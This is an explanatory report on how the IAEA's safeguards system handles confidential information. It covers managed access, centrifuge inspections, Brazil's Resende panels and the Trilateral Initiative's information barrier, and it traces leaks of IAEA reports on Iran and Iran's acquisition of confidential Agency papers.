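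The procedure is different for government secrets than for commercial ones. The NRC's *§ 95.36 Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* requires a company to show an inspector classified "National Security Information" if the NRC has named the inspector in a written authorisation, the inspector presents her credentials, and the information is relevant to the visit. The company may hand over copies only as the authorisation allows, and only after marking them for release to the IAEA.

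An authorisation under this section does not cover "Restricted Data", the American legal category for information on nuclear weapons and how to produce the material for them. This category includes much of centrifuge technology, so an inspector might see a classified delivery schedule for the plant but not the rotor design.

For five years after the visit, the company must keep a record of each document it released and when, and of the categories of document the inspector saw. If a secret later appeared in a newspaper, American investigators could use this American-held record to check whether the IAEA had ever received the document containing it, without relying on the IAEA's own records.

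### Managed access, step by step

A state can keep drawings on its own premises, but an inspector who walks through a building sees whatever is in view. The additional protocol greatly increased the number of buildings inspectors might enter, and its Article 7 lets the state control what they see there.

When a state submits its declaration, long before any visit, it may tell the Agency which places might need managed access. South Africa thought requiring this would be impractical, because no government could keep such a list current for every building. Belgium, Germany and South Korea wanted to drop the idea. The Secretariat reported that states had used the procedure easily in field trials and that it had helped to avoid surprises, but the final text makes it optional.

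Next, the Agency gives written notice of the visit, usually at least 24 hours ahead, with its reasons and the activities it plans. If inspectors are already on the site for an inspection and want to see another building, the notice can be two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. If the visit concerns an inconsistency in the declaration, the state normally gets a chance to explain before the Agency asks for access.

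The state then asks for managed access, which the article allows on only three grounds: preventing the spread of proliferation-sensitive information, meeting safety or physical protection requirements, and protecting commercially sensitive information. Germany had also proposed including "classified" information, but the committee left the word out after the Netherlands objected that a government could then label whatever it liked. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded from the negotiating record that the state alone still decides which of its items are sensitive within the three grounds.

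The state and the IAEA agree on the practical arrangements. The state might cover a machine, switch off a control screen or keep inspectors to a marked route. Inspectors can still look around, take photographs, wipe surfaces to collect dust and measure radiation, unless the arrangements rule out a particular activity.

Finally, the Agency judges whether it has seen enough to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If it has not seen enough, the state must find another way to satisfy it. In the committee, Brazil proposed limiting the Agency to resolving inconsistencies, which would have let a state with a consistent declaration keep much more out of view, but the proposal failed. The Agency must tell the state within 60 days what it did, and report the outcome of any question within 30 days of establishing that outcome.

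Inspectors may want to know whether a workshop that makes centrifuge parts has ever handled uranium. The owner can cover the machine tools and put the drawings away before the inspectors wipe dust from the benches and ventilation grilles. The dust can show whether uranium was present without revealing how to make a rotor. If the inspectors instead wanted to know how many rotors the workshop produces, covering the tools might hide the answer, and the two sides would have to agree on another method, such as checking the delivery records.

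Timing is the weak point, because a state needs time to cover what is sensitive, and a cheat could use the same time to remove evidence. Egypt wanted at least 48 hours' notice, and late in the talks Syria and Saudi Arabia asked for 48 or even 72. The Secretariat had by then argued for short notice, reporting that in the field trials, inspectors already at a location got into other places on the site within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The states in those trials had volunteered, so the results show that quick access is feasible, but not that a reluctant government would grant it. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the record on how the two sides should agree on managed access with only two hours' notice. Reaching agreement that quickly will be much easier for a state that has named its sensitive rooms in advance.

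A state has the right to use managed access but is not required to. Germany wanted to make it compulsory, arguing that the protocol extended safeguards into new areas. The Secretariat said it would be inappropriate to insist on it, so a state can still choose to show inspectors everything.

### Unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls

Enrichment companies had faced this problem well before the additional protocol. From 1980 to 1983, six countries with an interest in centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) worked with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The participants had to decide whether inspectors should enter the centrifuge halls. Inspectors who stayed outside could measure the uranium going in and out but could not see whether the operator had re-piped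 the machines to make weapons-grade material.

The project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may ask to enter a hall a limited number of times a year, without warning, and the operator must let them in within two hours. They follow an agreed route, compare the pipework with what they expect, and can measure the enrichment of the gas in the pipes. The centrifuges stay inside their casings, so the rotors, bearings and operating speeds remain hidden.

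The delay gives the operator time to put sensitive items away. It does little for a cheat so long as re-piping takes much longer than two hours to undo. The rest is a matter of probability. If illicit pipework would stay in place for d days and inspectors make n visits a year at random, the chance that at least one visit catches it is roughly:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − d/365)ⁿ

With invented figures of 30 days and twelve visits, this comes to about 64%, and with four visits about 29%. Either figure might worry a government planning a secret weapon, but the lower one is far from certainty, and both assume that the inspectors recognise what they see.

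An inspector who finds the expected pipes and a normal enrichment level can conclude that the hall was not making highly enriched uranium at the time of the visit. She can conclude less about whether the plant is secretly bringing in extra natural uranium and enriching it to the declared level. The hall may look normal in that case, so inspectors have to rely on cameras, scales and surprise checks where cylinders enter and leave. From the 1990s, wipe samples for uranium dust gave them stronger evidence on whether a plant had secretly made highly enriched uranium, because particles remain after the original piping is restored. The samples help less with surplus production at the declared level, because its dust looks the same as dust from legitimate production.

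### The panels at Resende

In 2004, before its enrichment plant at Resende started up, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. The Brazilian navy had developed the centrifuges, and Brazil said it was protecting its own technology. Brazil had no additional protocol, so the protocol's Article 7 did not apply, and Brazil and the IAEA had to negotiate under the existing safeguards agreement. Late that year they agreed that inspectors would get a better view of the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, while the centrifuges themselves stayed behind panels.

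Even the outside of a centrifuge gives something away. The physicist Paul Dirac worked out the theoretical limit on how much separation one machine can do:

maximum separative power ∝ rotor length × (wall speed)⁴

A centrifuge's casing shows roughly how long the rotor is, and the casing's diameter and fittings may give an expert further clues. The rotor's speed matters far more, but it can't be determined by looking at the casing. Brazil could therefore reasonably claim that seeing the machines would reveal something about their performance, though not the whole design.

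Inspectors can estimate the plant's work without seeing the machines, by weighing the uranium and measuring its enrichment on the way in and out. The standard measure is separative work:

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the weights of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. To make one tonne of uranium at 4%, a plant that leaves 0.3% in its waste needs about 9 tonnes of natural uranium and does about 5.3 tonnes of separative work. The accounts would show these amounts even with the panels in place.

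The declared cylinders show only how much the plant produced, not how much it could produce. If the hidden machines were twice as powerful as Brazil declared and ran half the time, the cylinders could look the same. Inspectors could conclude that the measured material was where it should be and that the visible pipes had no undeclared exit. But they could no longer independently assess the plant's capacity, which matters for judging how fast a state could make weapons material if it decided to. Some outside analysts suspected that the panels hid a design copied from abroad. The safeguards arrangement could not settle that, because it was meant only to account for uranium.

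The compromise also set an awkward precedent. Another government could cite Brazil and ask for the same screens, and the Agency would have to explain why that government's plant was different.

### A machine that answers only yes or no

Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, Russia and the United States considered putting plutonium from dismantled warheads under IAEA verification. Some of the plutonium was still in shapes that would reveal weapon design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors therefore had to check a closed container without learning the exact mass, isotopic make-up or shape of its contents.

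Ordinary detectors would have given too much away. Plutonium emits gamma rays whose energies reveal its isotopes, and plutonium-240 emits neutrons in bursts that make it possible to estimate its amount. Together these give the total:

total plutonium = mass of plutonium-240 ÷ plutonium-240's share of the total

To use invented figures, if 0.24 kilograms of plutonium-240 makes up 6% of the plutonium, the total is 4 kilograms. A weapons designer would be interested in that total, and even more interested in the detailed gamma spectrum.

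The three parties worked on an information barrier to keep such figures inside the equipment. The detectors and computer sit in a shielded enclosure. The computer checks whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is low enough for weapons-grade material, and whether the mass is above an agreed threshold. It lights a green or red lamp for each result. The equipment does not store the measurements, and a switch cuts the power if someone opens the enclosure during a measurement.

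Three green lamps would let the inspector conclude that the container held more than the agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. She would not know whether the plutonium came from a warhead or how far it exceeded the threshold. If the threshold were 2 kilograms, someone could remove nearly half of a 4-kilogram piece and the lamps would stay green. The Agency would have to rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody had opened the container since the measurement.

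Trust in the equipment was a harder problem. The host country has to be sure that the box leaks no secrets, so it wants to build the box or at least control it. The inspector needs to know that the box is actually measuring the object, and that no hidden switch turns the lamps green on command. She can't check the raw data, because the box is designed to hide it. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. She can also test the box on unclassified plutonium whose properties both sides know. But once the box has measured a secret object, the host is unlikely to let her take it away for examination.

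Engineers built prototypes, and lawyers drafted a model verification agreement. Neither Russia nor the United States submitted any warhead plutonium for verification before the initiative ended in 2002.

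## Why do confidential IAEA reports keep reaching the press?

Panels and sealed files can keep a secret from reaching Vienna, but once the Director General puts a fact in a report to the Board, every member state can read it. News agencies have often obtained the reports on Iran within hours. The leaks go back more than twenty years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ask Nuclear Agency to Rebuke Iran Over Activities*, a report on Iran's secret uranium imports leaked in June 2003, the week before the Board was to discuss it.

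### From the Secretariat to the newspapers

The Director General reports on Iran every quarter before the Board meets, and sends extra reports when something important happens, as Reuters explained in *IAEA talks to Iran about recent findings after report of high enrichment* (2023). In 2024, for example, the IAEA's chronology lists two reports dated 27 May for a Board meeting on 3 June. A diplomat in Vienna needs that week to send the text to her capital, have specialists check the figures and get instructions on what to say. During that week, many people may hold the report before the Board has discussed it.

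Governments get the reports from GovAtom, the Agency's restricted website for Board documents. *GovAtom*, a page on the Agency's site by Jensby, Chong Mejia de Requat and Glass, explains that accounts are open to Board members, staff at the permanent missions of all member states, and officials in national nuclear authorities. To open an account, the applicant's mission signs and stamps a form and sends it to the Agency. When the user changes jobs, somebody should fill in another form to close the account. Each government therefore decides which of its own people need to know, and the Agency depends on it to report who has left.

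In the 2021 letter that the IAEA circulated for Iran, Ambassador Gharib Abadi said there were more than 1,000 users, including people who had left their missions but still had active accounts. He gave no source for the figure, but it isn't surprising, since it comes to five or six accounts for each of the roughly 180 member states.

According to McIntosh and Burr, Board documents also go to the United Nations, some of its specialised agencies and certain other intergovernmental organisations. An IAEA official told them that the Agency was "not in control of how the recipients treat the documents". Reports on the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief, went to the Board and the Security Council at the same time. Gharib Abadi complained that Iran did not know how the Secretariat sent them to the Council, and that the Council released some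 before the Board had decided to release them.

According to a 1996 proposal that McIntosh and Burr obtained, the Secretariat once marked some papers for participants only and did not give them to all member states. The Board later changed its rules to involve states without a seat. This was fair, since those states are also members and the Board's decisions affect them, but it made the papers harder to protect. The Secretariat also admitted that nobody had ever defined the markings "restricted distribution" and "for official use only". Each government handled the documents by its own national rules, so the same report may be better protected in one country than in another.

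News agencies publish the main findings, and think tanks then work through the details. The Agency issued a report on Iran on 4 March 2023, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comments on the Recent IAEA NPT Safeguards Report and Joint Iran/IAEA Statement* (2023) appeared two days later. The Board was still discussing Iran on 8 March.

The last step is formal release, which the Agency calls derestriction. A report dated 19 February 2015 leaked, and the Board released it on 4 March after a member state asked for this during the meeting. It had been officially restricted for less than two weeks. A diplomat who leaks a report like that may feel he is only publishing it early. But a report issued between Board meetings can stay restricted for much longer.

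### The Natanz report

That happened in December 2020. On 2 December, Iran told the Agency that the operator of its underground enrichment plant at Natanz intended to install three more cascades, or linked groups, of IR-2m centrifuges, an advanced type. Grossi reported this to the Board and the Security Council on 4 December in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), which is two short paragraphs long and quotes Iran's letter.

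Reuters had the report the same day. Its article *Iran plans to install more advanced atomic centrifuges underground* (2020) described the plan as a breach of the nuclear deal that would put pressure on Joe Biden, then the US president-elect. Iran's letter was therefore in the press two days after it was dated. The Board did not release the report until 4 March 2021.

*Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Gharib Abadi protested on Twitter that the report had appeared in the media before Board members could find it. He added that if neither the Agency nor its members were to blame, the Agency should reconsider using GovAtom. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador in Vienna, thought better protection was a good idea but asked whether it would help. Gharib Abadi soon promised legal action. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran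 Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* quotes him as saying that all correspondence between Iran and the Agency is confidential and that the Agency has the main responsibility for protecting it.

This leak seems to have done little technical harm. The report gave the number and type of the machines but nothing about how to build or run them. The press also told Iran's enemies little that they could not learn officially. Israel, for example, is a member of the IAEA, so its mission can read Board reports like any other. But Iran lost control over the timing. It had to defend the decision in public at once, when the formal procedure would have given it three months.

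Ulyanov had complained more sharply that June. In a tweet quoted in Iran News' *Leaked IAEA confidential report on Iran outrageous*, he wrote that Western news agencies had published a report on Iran five minutes after its distribution, and that confidentiality at the Agency "doesn't work at all". TASS's *Iranian report leak reveals lack of confidentiality in IAEA* dates the complaint to 5 June 2020 and mentions a similar leak on 3 March. The five-minute figure is Ulyanov's own, though TASS also reports him saying that it took only minutes.

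### A leak before there was a report

The leak of February 2023 was more serious, because it came before the Board had received anything. On 19 February, Bloomberg News reported that inspectors in Iran had detected uranium enriched to 84%, close to weapons grade. Iran had been enriching to 60%. The Agency first declined to comment to Reuters, then said on Twitter that it was discussing recent verification results with Iran and would inform the Board "as appropriate". Diplomats said that evening that the Agency had issued no report about it, according to Listening Express' *IAEA Talks to Iran After Reports of High Uranium Enrichment* (2023). Iran rejected the claim.

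Nine days later Grossi confirmed most of it. In January, inspectors had found particles enriched to 83.7% at Fordow, Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain, according to RFE/RL's *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Confirms Inspectors Found Particles Of Near Weapons-Grade Uranium* (2023). The Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency* summarises Iran's explanation, which the Agency's report also included. Iran called the enrichment level an "unintended fluctuation" that occurred when it began enriching to 60% or changed the feed cylinder.

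The leaked number was right, but the public had it for nine days without the context. Particles in a sample show that some uranium reached that level, but not how much did or whether anyone meant it to. Grossi said at a press conference on 4 March that it was not the Agency's job to determine Iran's intentions, but that it had to understand what had happened. By the time he could say this, governments and newspapers had been arguing for two weeks about whether Iran was making bomb material.

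In Tehran, beside the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, the IAEA chief said he got frustrated when confidential reports on Iran leaked before their official release. *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked*, from the Iranian news agency Tasnim, paraphrases the remark and does not report him blaming anyone.

If the Agency had not yet issued a report, nobody could have taken the 84% figure from one on GovAtom. The figure must have come, directly or through others, from somebody who already knew the results, perhaps a member of the Secretariat, an Iranian official, or a government that one of them had told. Unnamed diplomats also supplied details for the Reuters story in BusinessLIVE (2023), but they may have heard them from any of these people. Closing GovAtom would not have prevented this leak, and the case for blaming member states alone is weaker here than in 2020.

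### Iran's complaints of 2005 and 2021

Iran was making the same complaint long before GovAtom became its main target. In March 2005 its delegate Cyrus Nasseri told the Board that confidentiality had not been kept despite Iran's repeated requests, and that the threat of military attack made this more worrying (Iran Watch, *Iran Expresses Concern to IAEA on Revelations of Confidential Information*, 2005). That September, Iran set out its position at length in a paper that the Agency circulated as INFCIRC/657 (IAEA, *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission*, 2005).

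Iran wrote that the Director General's reports had "always" reached the Western media before the Board met. Its latest example was the Deputy Director General's report on Iranian plutonium research, which it said had leaked before he presented it to the Board in June 2005. Iran argued that selective use of technical material had confused almost every Board member and damaged the Agency's reputation for impartiality. It acknowledged that Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, had told his staff to respect confidentiality, but said it had seen no result. It asked the Agency to bear in mind that Israel or armed opposition groups might attack Iranian plants.

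Parts of the same paper also weaken Iran's case. Iran used it to publish technical details of its own, including the Agency's estimate that Iranian researchers had separated about 200 milligrams of plutonium. It also complained that the Agency had not properly told the Board and the public that visits to military sites had disproved American allegations. Iran was entitled to publish its own information and understandably wanted to correct the record, but it objected partly to which details came out, since it wanted more publicity for findings in its favour.

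Iran also conceded that the Director General was not to blame for the length of his reports, because the member states had asked for them. At each meeting the Board wanted a comprehensive account, which repeated the history of Iran's programme. Iran would have preferred a short update. This proposal was sensible and more modest than its later ones, but it would have done more to shorten the reports than to protect confidential information, because, as Iran pointed out, the earlier reports were already on the Agency's website.

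By 2021 Gharib Abadi had turned the complaint into a legal case about excessive detail, weak markings and publication without Iran's consent. He objected to the detail in the Agency's informal technical briefings as well as in its reports. To reduce the number of readers, he wanted the Agency to replace GovAtom for reports on Iran and send them only to Board members. He also asked the Director General to remind governments of their duty to protect what they read and to investigate possible breaches, and he suggested an independent commission on confidentiality.

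### Does the Board need so much detail?

The usual reply to Iran is that the Board can't judge compliance without the facts. The Natanz report is a good test of this because it was so short. Under the nuclear deal, Iran could use only first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges at the underground plant. If Grossi had written that Iran planned to install more machines there without naming the type, the Board could not have told whether this broke the deal. In 2023 the Board needed to know the enrichment level and the plant, because a fluctuation to 61% would have meant something quite different from one to 83.7%.

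Other details, such as exact quantities, are harder to defend. The Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% when Israel attacked in June 2025, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, according to a Reuters story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. Had the Agency rounded this to 440, the Board would have lost almost nothing, since that is still enough for about ten weapons. But Iran would have gained almost nothing either, because the last 900 grams don't matter to an attacker or competitor.

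Gharib Abadi had a better point about the construction and operation of plants. Board members may want to know that a new hall exists and when it will start operating. They have less use for details of the building progress on each part of it, which might be more useful to somebody choosing a target. The Secretariat could leave out such details without hiding any violation, and the Board could ask for them if it had a reason.

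However, even a report with fairly little detail would contain something worth leaking. The two facts that made headlines, the centrifuge type and the enrichment level, were the ones the Board most needed.

### Would fewer readers help?

Suppose that each person with an account has the same small chance p of passing on a given report, independently of everyone else. With n accounts:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

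If the chance of a leak from each account were 0.5%, an invented figure, a thousand accounts would make a leak more than 99% certain. If only the 35 Board members had access, with the same number of accounts each, a little over 190 accounts would remain and the chance would fall to about 62%. Gharib Abadi is therefore right that the number of readers matters, and removing the accounts of people who have left their jobs would have no drawback.

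The calculation probably overstates the benefit of his proposal, because it treats leaks as accidents spread evenly over the membership. Any deliberate leaks would come from governments that care how the world sees Iran's programme, and those governments tend to be on the Board. The United States, Britain, France and Germany have submitted the resolutions against Iran there, and Russia and China have opposed the recent ones. Limiting the reports to the Board would mostly exclude states with less at stake in the dispute, and those states would then vote on safeguards in the General Conference with less information than they have now.

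Marking the reports with the stricter label "confidential" has a similar weakness, because the label would not bind the governments that read them unless those governments agreed on what it required.

### What is known about who leaked

Direct evidence of why the reports leak is rare. In February 2004, the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran’s Nuclear Disclosure* described a 13-page report on Iran that the newspaper got on the day the Agency issued it to the Board. "A Western diplomat provided a copy," the article said. The reporters also had a foreign intelligence agency's written analysis of why an Iranian vice-president had just left for Pakistan. It looks as though officials were trying to shape the story and had not just been careless with a document. But the newspaper did not name the diplomat's country or say whether the two documents came from the same source.

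The rest is mostly inference and accusation. Ulyanov said he was "absolutely sure" the Secretariat was not at fault in 2020. He blamed "some individual Member States" that he said hoped to create an unhealthy atmosphere around Iran, but named none and offered no proof. Russia was also defending Iran against those same states. The emptywheel blog post *Once Again, Iran Protests IAEA Leaks* (2014) quotes a press report that Israel was suspected of a series of leaks about Iranian weapons experiments, but the quoted passage does not establish that Israel was the source of any particular leak.

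Gharib Abadi's letter supports the view that recipients are the likelier source. He wrote that the media get the Director General's reports either through GovAtom or through the member states that use it. Iran and Russia broadly agree on this point, although he complained separately about former staff and Iran has made much graver accusations about inspectors. The timing also points to recipients. If the source were usually an inspector or an official who had helped draft the report, more stories would probably appear in the days before distribution. A report that reaches the press minutes afterwards more likely came from one of the many people who had just received it. But a staff member could wait until then to avoid suspicion, so the timing doesn't rule out the Secretariat.

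Reporters' descriptions of their sources reveal little about who leaked. The emptywheel post notes that the Vienna correspondents of Reuters and AP often relied on "diplomats", a word that covers well over a hundred missions. Its example was a Reuters story in October 2014 that IAEA experts might soon visit Tehran. Iran's ambassador called this a leak of classified information and said it confirmed Iran's misgivings about spying in the Agency. People on both sides, including Iranians, would know the date of a meeting. When Iran treats such a story as equivalent to a leaked safeguards report, it is harder to tell how many serious breaches there have been.

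The leaks have continued through much larger crises. In 2025 Francois Murphy of Reuters saw a confidential report on Iran's past nuclear work that the Board had requested. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* describes another leaked report, in which the Agency told its members after the June 2025 war that it could not verify the size of the uranium stockpile at the affected sites.

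### The case for publishing more

Many outside experts think the Agency keeps too much secret. McIntosh and Burr collected their complaints in 2015. Henry Sokolski, who runs a non-proliferation think tank in Washington, remembered seeing an unpublished report on how often surveillance cameras in one country had been out of action. That information might be useful to a state trying to cheat, but also to the governments that rely on those cameras. Anna Weichselbraun, a researcher and former intern in the safeguards department, thought the Agency was afraid of criticism and that its secrecy hid a good deal of excellent work.

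Under the 1996 policy, the Board was to release most of its documents after about two years. In practice it released very few apart from the reports on Iran. It has been quickest to publish about Iran, whose file is unusually sensitive, and political interest seems to explain this better than any judgement about which documents could do harm. The Board kept even the minutes of its 1950s meetings closed, but historians have found some of them in British and American government archives, because member states apply their own rules to old papers as they do to new ones.

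The main dispute is over the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report. The Agency publishes a short statement of its conclusions about all states, but only governments get the longer report, which contains the inspection results and problems behind those conclusions. In 1996 the Secretariat proposed exempting this report from the two-year rule. It appears to have changed its position later, since Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, said in 2015 that the Secretariat had repeatedly proposed releasing the report but the Board had not agreed.

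Governments themselves have been getting less information from the IAEA's safeguards report. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper on the website of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, compares three editions. The edition for 2000 showed how often inspectors had met two goals: checking enough to conclude that no significant quantity of material had gone missing over the accounting period, and checking often enough to notice a sudden diversion. At the 276 facilities with material that could go into a bomb without further enrichment or irradiation, inspectors fully met the quantity goal in 88% of cases and partly met it in another 7%. That edition also analysed the failures, without naming the plant or the country.

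The 2010 edition had less detail but still gave results. In states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no additional protocol, inspectors had met their objectives at six of the eight enrichment plants they evaluated. The 2015 edition recorded 1,707 person-days of inspection at 11 such plants but gave no results, so governments could not tell whether inspectors had done enough to support the Agency's conclusions. The paper accepts that some of the change came from a new way of planning safeguards, but argues that the Agency still sets these objectives and could report on them without breaking confidentiality.

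This argument is strong for large groups, such as the 182 power reactors in the 2000 figures, because nobody could work out which of them had fallen short. It is weaker for small groups. Brazil and Iran were among the few states that had enrichment plants but no additional protocol, so an informed reader could make a good guess at where the two missed objectives were. The paper points out that a missed objective is not evidence of diversion, and it may only mean that a camera failed, but a newspaper might not explain that. The Agency could publish results by type of plant for the larger groups and merge the smaller ones, which would protect individual states fairly well and still let outsiders see whether inspections were getting better or worse.

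The Board could go further and release each report on Iran the day it goes out, since it usually publishes them in the end. A leaker would then have nothing to gain, and journalists would get the full text, including Iran's explanation. Iran would object that it had not consented, and the wording of its safeguards agreement would give it a good case. The Director General might also write less if he knew that every line would be public at once, and save the sensitive parts for the informal briefings, which may leave no written report for other governments to check later.

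## Have IAEA documents been stolen or leaked by insiders?

Iran has held confidential IAEA papers that it had no right to see. The Agency's own finding and documents that Israel took from Tehran both support this, but nobody has explained publicly how Iran got the papers. The accusations against individual staff members, which come mostly from Iran, have much less evidence behind them.

### The IAEA papers in Iran's archive

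In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a storage site in Tehran and took more than 100,000 documents and files on Iran's past nuclear work, including some IAEA documents. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, Wall Street Journal, 2022) reported that Iranian military and nuclear officials had obtained confidential Agency reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials wrote comments on the reports and discussed how to respond to the Agency's investigation. They wrote in the Iranian papers that they had obtained the reports through "intelligence methods".

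On 19 May 2004, while the Agency was looking into signs that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, Iranian officials received an IAEA document about a heavy-water plant near Arak, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers*. (Heavy water is a coolant for a type of reactor that can produce plutonium for weapons.) The document contained what the Agency knew about the site and 18 questions it intended to ask. Iran's intelligence service gave the officials three days' warning of the inspection.

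Ali Shamkhani, then defence minister, received scans of 27 pages, according to The Jerusalem Post. A separate set of 114 pages, on Iran's uranium conversion work and on nuclear material from China, went to Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Israel and many Western analysts regard as the head of Iran's weapons programme.

A list of planned questions is particularly useful to a state under investigation because it shows what the inspectors already know and, by omission, what they haven't noticed. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told the Journal that Iran could admit to what the Agency knew and better hide the rest. The Iranian officials discussed responses such as falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived.

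One of the cover stories concerned who had run a uranium mine. *Gchine Coverup Part 3* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) examines the files on it and concludes that Iran disguised a military project as a civilian one. In 2008 the Agency reported that the documents supported Iran's explanation, and in 2015 it only partly revised that view. If Albright and Burkhard are right, the deception worked for years. But Iran might have managed it without the Agency's papers, since it could easily have guessed that inspectors would ask who had run the mine.

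### How good is the evidence?

The Journal said it got access to the documents from a Middle Eastern intelligence agency whose country opposes Iran's nuclear programme. On 31 May 2022 Naftali Bennett, then Israel's prime minister, accused Iran of stealing them and released eight files, according to AFP's *Israel accuses Iran of stealing documents from UN nuclear watchdog* (2022). Neither the Agency nor Iranian officials would comment on the Journal's article.

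The best independent support comes from a former IAEA official, who told the Journal that the Agency documents it had seen were authentic. The official would be less able to vouch for the Persian notes that came with the IAEA reports, so this is weaker evidence about the notes.

It is simpler to suppose that Iran had obtained the IAEA papers found in the Tehran archive than that Israel added them to make forged notes convincing. But even if Israel did add them, an internal Agency paper had reached a government that should not have had it. Israel could have got an ordinary Board report legitimately, as a member state, but a list of questions for an inspection that had not yet taken place would have been much harder to get.

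The phrase "intelligence methods" doesn't specify how the documents were obtained. It could mean recruiting an employee, breaking in somewhere in Vienna, getting the papers from a friendly government, or searching an inspector's luggage in a Tehran hotel. Albright called the affair "a serious breach of IAEA internal security". That is probably right in the broad sense that the Agency lost control of its papers, but that doesn't show that an insider handed them over.

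Iran made its long formal complaint about leaks to the press in September 2005. If the archive is genuine, Iranian officials were circulating the Agency's confidential reports among themselves around the same time. Iran could still have been right about the press leaks. Fifteen years later, in another letter that the IAEA circulated, Iran argued that future cooperation between the Agency and its members "absolutely relies" on the Agency's ability to protect safeguards information.

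### The Agency's finding of May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General for a comprehensive assessment of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran, including a full account of how far Iran had cooperated. The IAEA responded with *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May 2025 and usually known by its document number, GOV/2025/25.

In that report the Agency told its members that it had "conclusive evidence" of Iran actively collecting and analysing the Agency's highly confidential documents. This raised serious concerns about Iran's willingness to cooperate and could undermine the Agency's work there, the report said, as quoted in a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The documents included questions that inspectors meant to ask in upcoming inspections, according to Albright,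 Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. They wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, so they had reason to present the finding as strongly as possible, yet they noted that the Agency did not discuss how Iran had obtained the documents.

Grossi took questions about it at a press conference on 9 June. He said the matter dated back "a few years" and that the Agency had determined "with all clarity" that its documents were in the hands of Iranian authorities. He called this bad and incompatible with the spirit of cooperation. A reporter asked whether these were really Iranian documents that Israel had seized and given to the Agency. Grossi said no, and added that the Agency received documents from member states and made its own assessments.

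That answer does not make clear whether the finding concerns the same papers as the Journal's article. Both cases involve advance knowledge of inspectors' questions. Albright and Burkhard say that the Agency received the Iranian archive in 2018 or 2019, so "a few years ago" might refer to when the Agency learned of the theft, not when Iran committed it. But Grossi could have meant a more recent theft. If so, Iran would have obtained confidential papers at least twice, and whatever the Agency did after the first loss would not have prevented the second.

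Iran replied on 3 June in a long note, the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran called the accusation "slanderous", said that the Agency had presented no proof or document, and demanded that the Agency withdraw the charge. Iran said it would keep the matter on its agenda until then. In much of the rest of the note, Iran attacks the Agency's reliance on material from Israel. The paragraph on the stolen papers does not mention the files that Bennett had released three years earlier.

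Iran's complaint about procedure is fair, because an accuser who claims to have conclusive evidence should normally show some of it, and Grossi gave the press only his assurance. The Agency may have had good reasons to withhold evidence that could reveal who supplied it or which internal files are missing. Still, the Agency made the charge in a formal report to its Board, which it must have known Iran would contest, and the published archive files also suggest that Iran had the papers. Together, the report and the files make a strong case that Iran had them, but they don't identify anyone who gave them to Iran.

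### Internal papers from Vienna

The best public evidence of a leak from within the Secretariat is an internal IAEA document on whether Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. The Associated Press published excerpts in September 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank, then published more in *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009). That paper's introduction described a debate among Agency officials over how much of the Agency's findings on possible Iranian weapons work to make public.

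The document was a staff draft that the Agency had not sent to the Board, so it can't have leaked through GovAtom. Someone on the staff probably leaked it, or gave it to a government that did. An official who thought the Agency was too cautious would have had a motive, since publication achieved what the internal debate had not. The Agency responded at the time that it had no concrete proof of an Iranian weapons programme, but it did not address the leak.

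Officials on the other side of the argument seem to have talked as well. Common Dreams (2008), a left-leaning American news site, cited a "source close to the IAEA" in Vienna who said that some officials wanted the Agency to acknowledge serious questions about whether the intelligence was fabricated. The source may not have been an employee, but must have heard about the argument from somebody involved in it. Common Dreams (2009) later argued that the excerpts showed suspicions, not real evidence, and relied almost entirely on disputed intelligence documents.

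Another document reached the Associated Press (AP) in August 2015. It was an arrangement between the Agency and Iran for checking Parchin, a military site where the Agency suspected past weapons work. According to the AP's account, summarised in VOA News' *Document* (2015), Iran would use its own inspectors and equipment there. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, replied that suggesting the Agency had handed inspections over to Iran misrepresented the arrangement.

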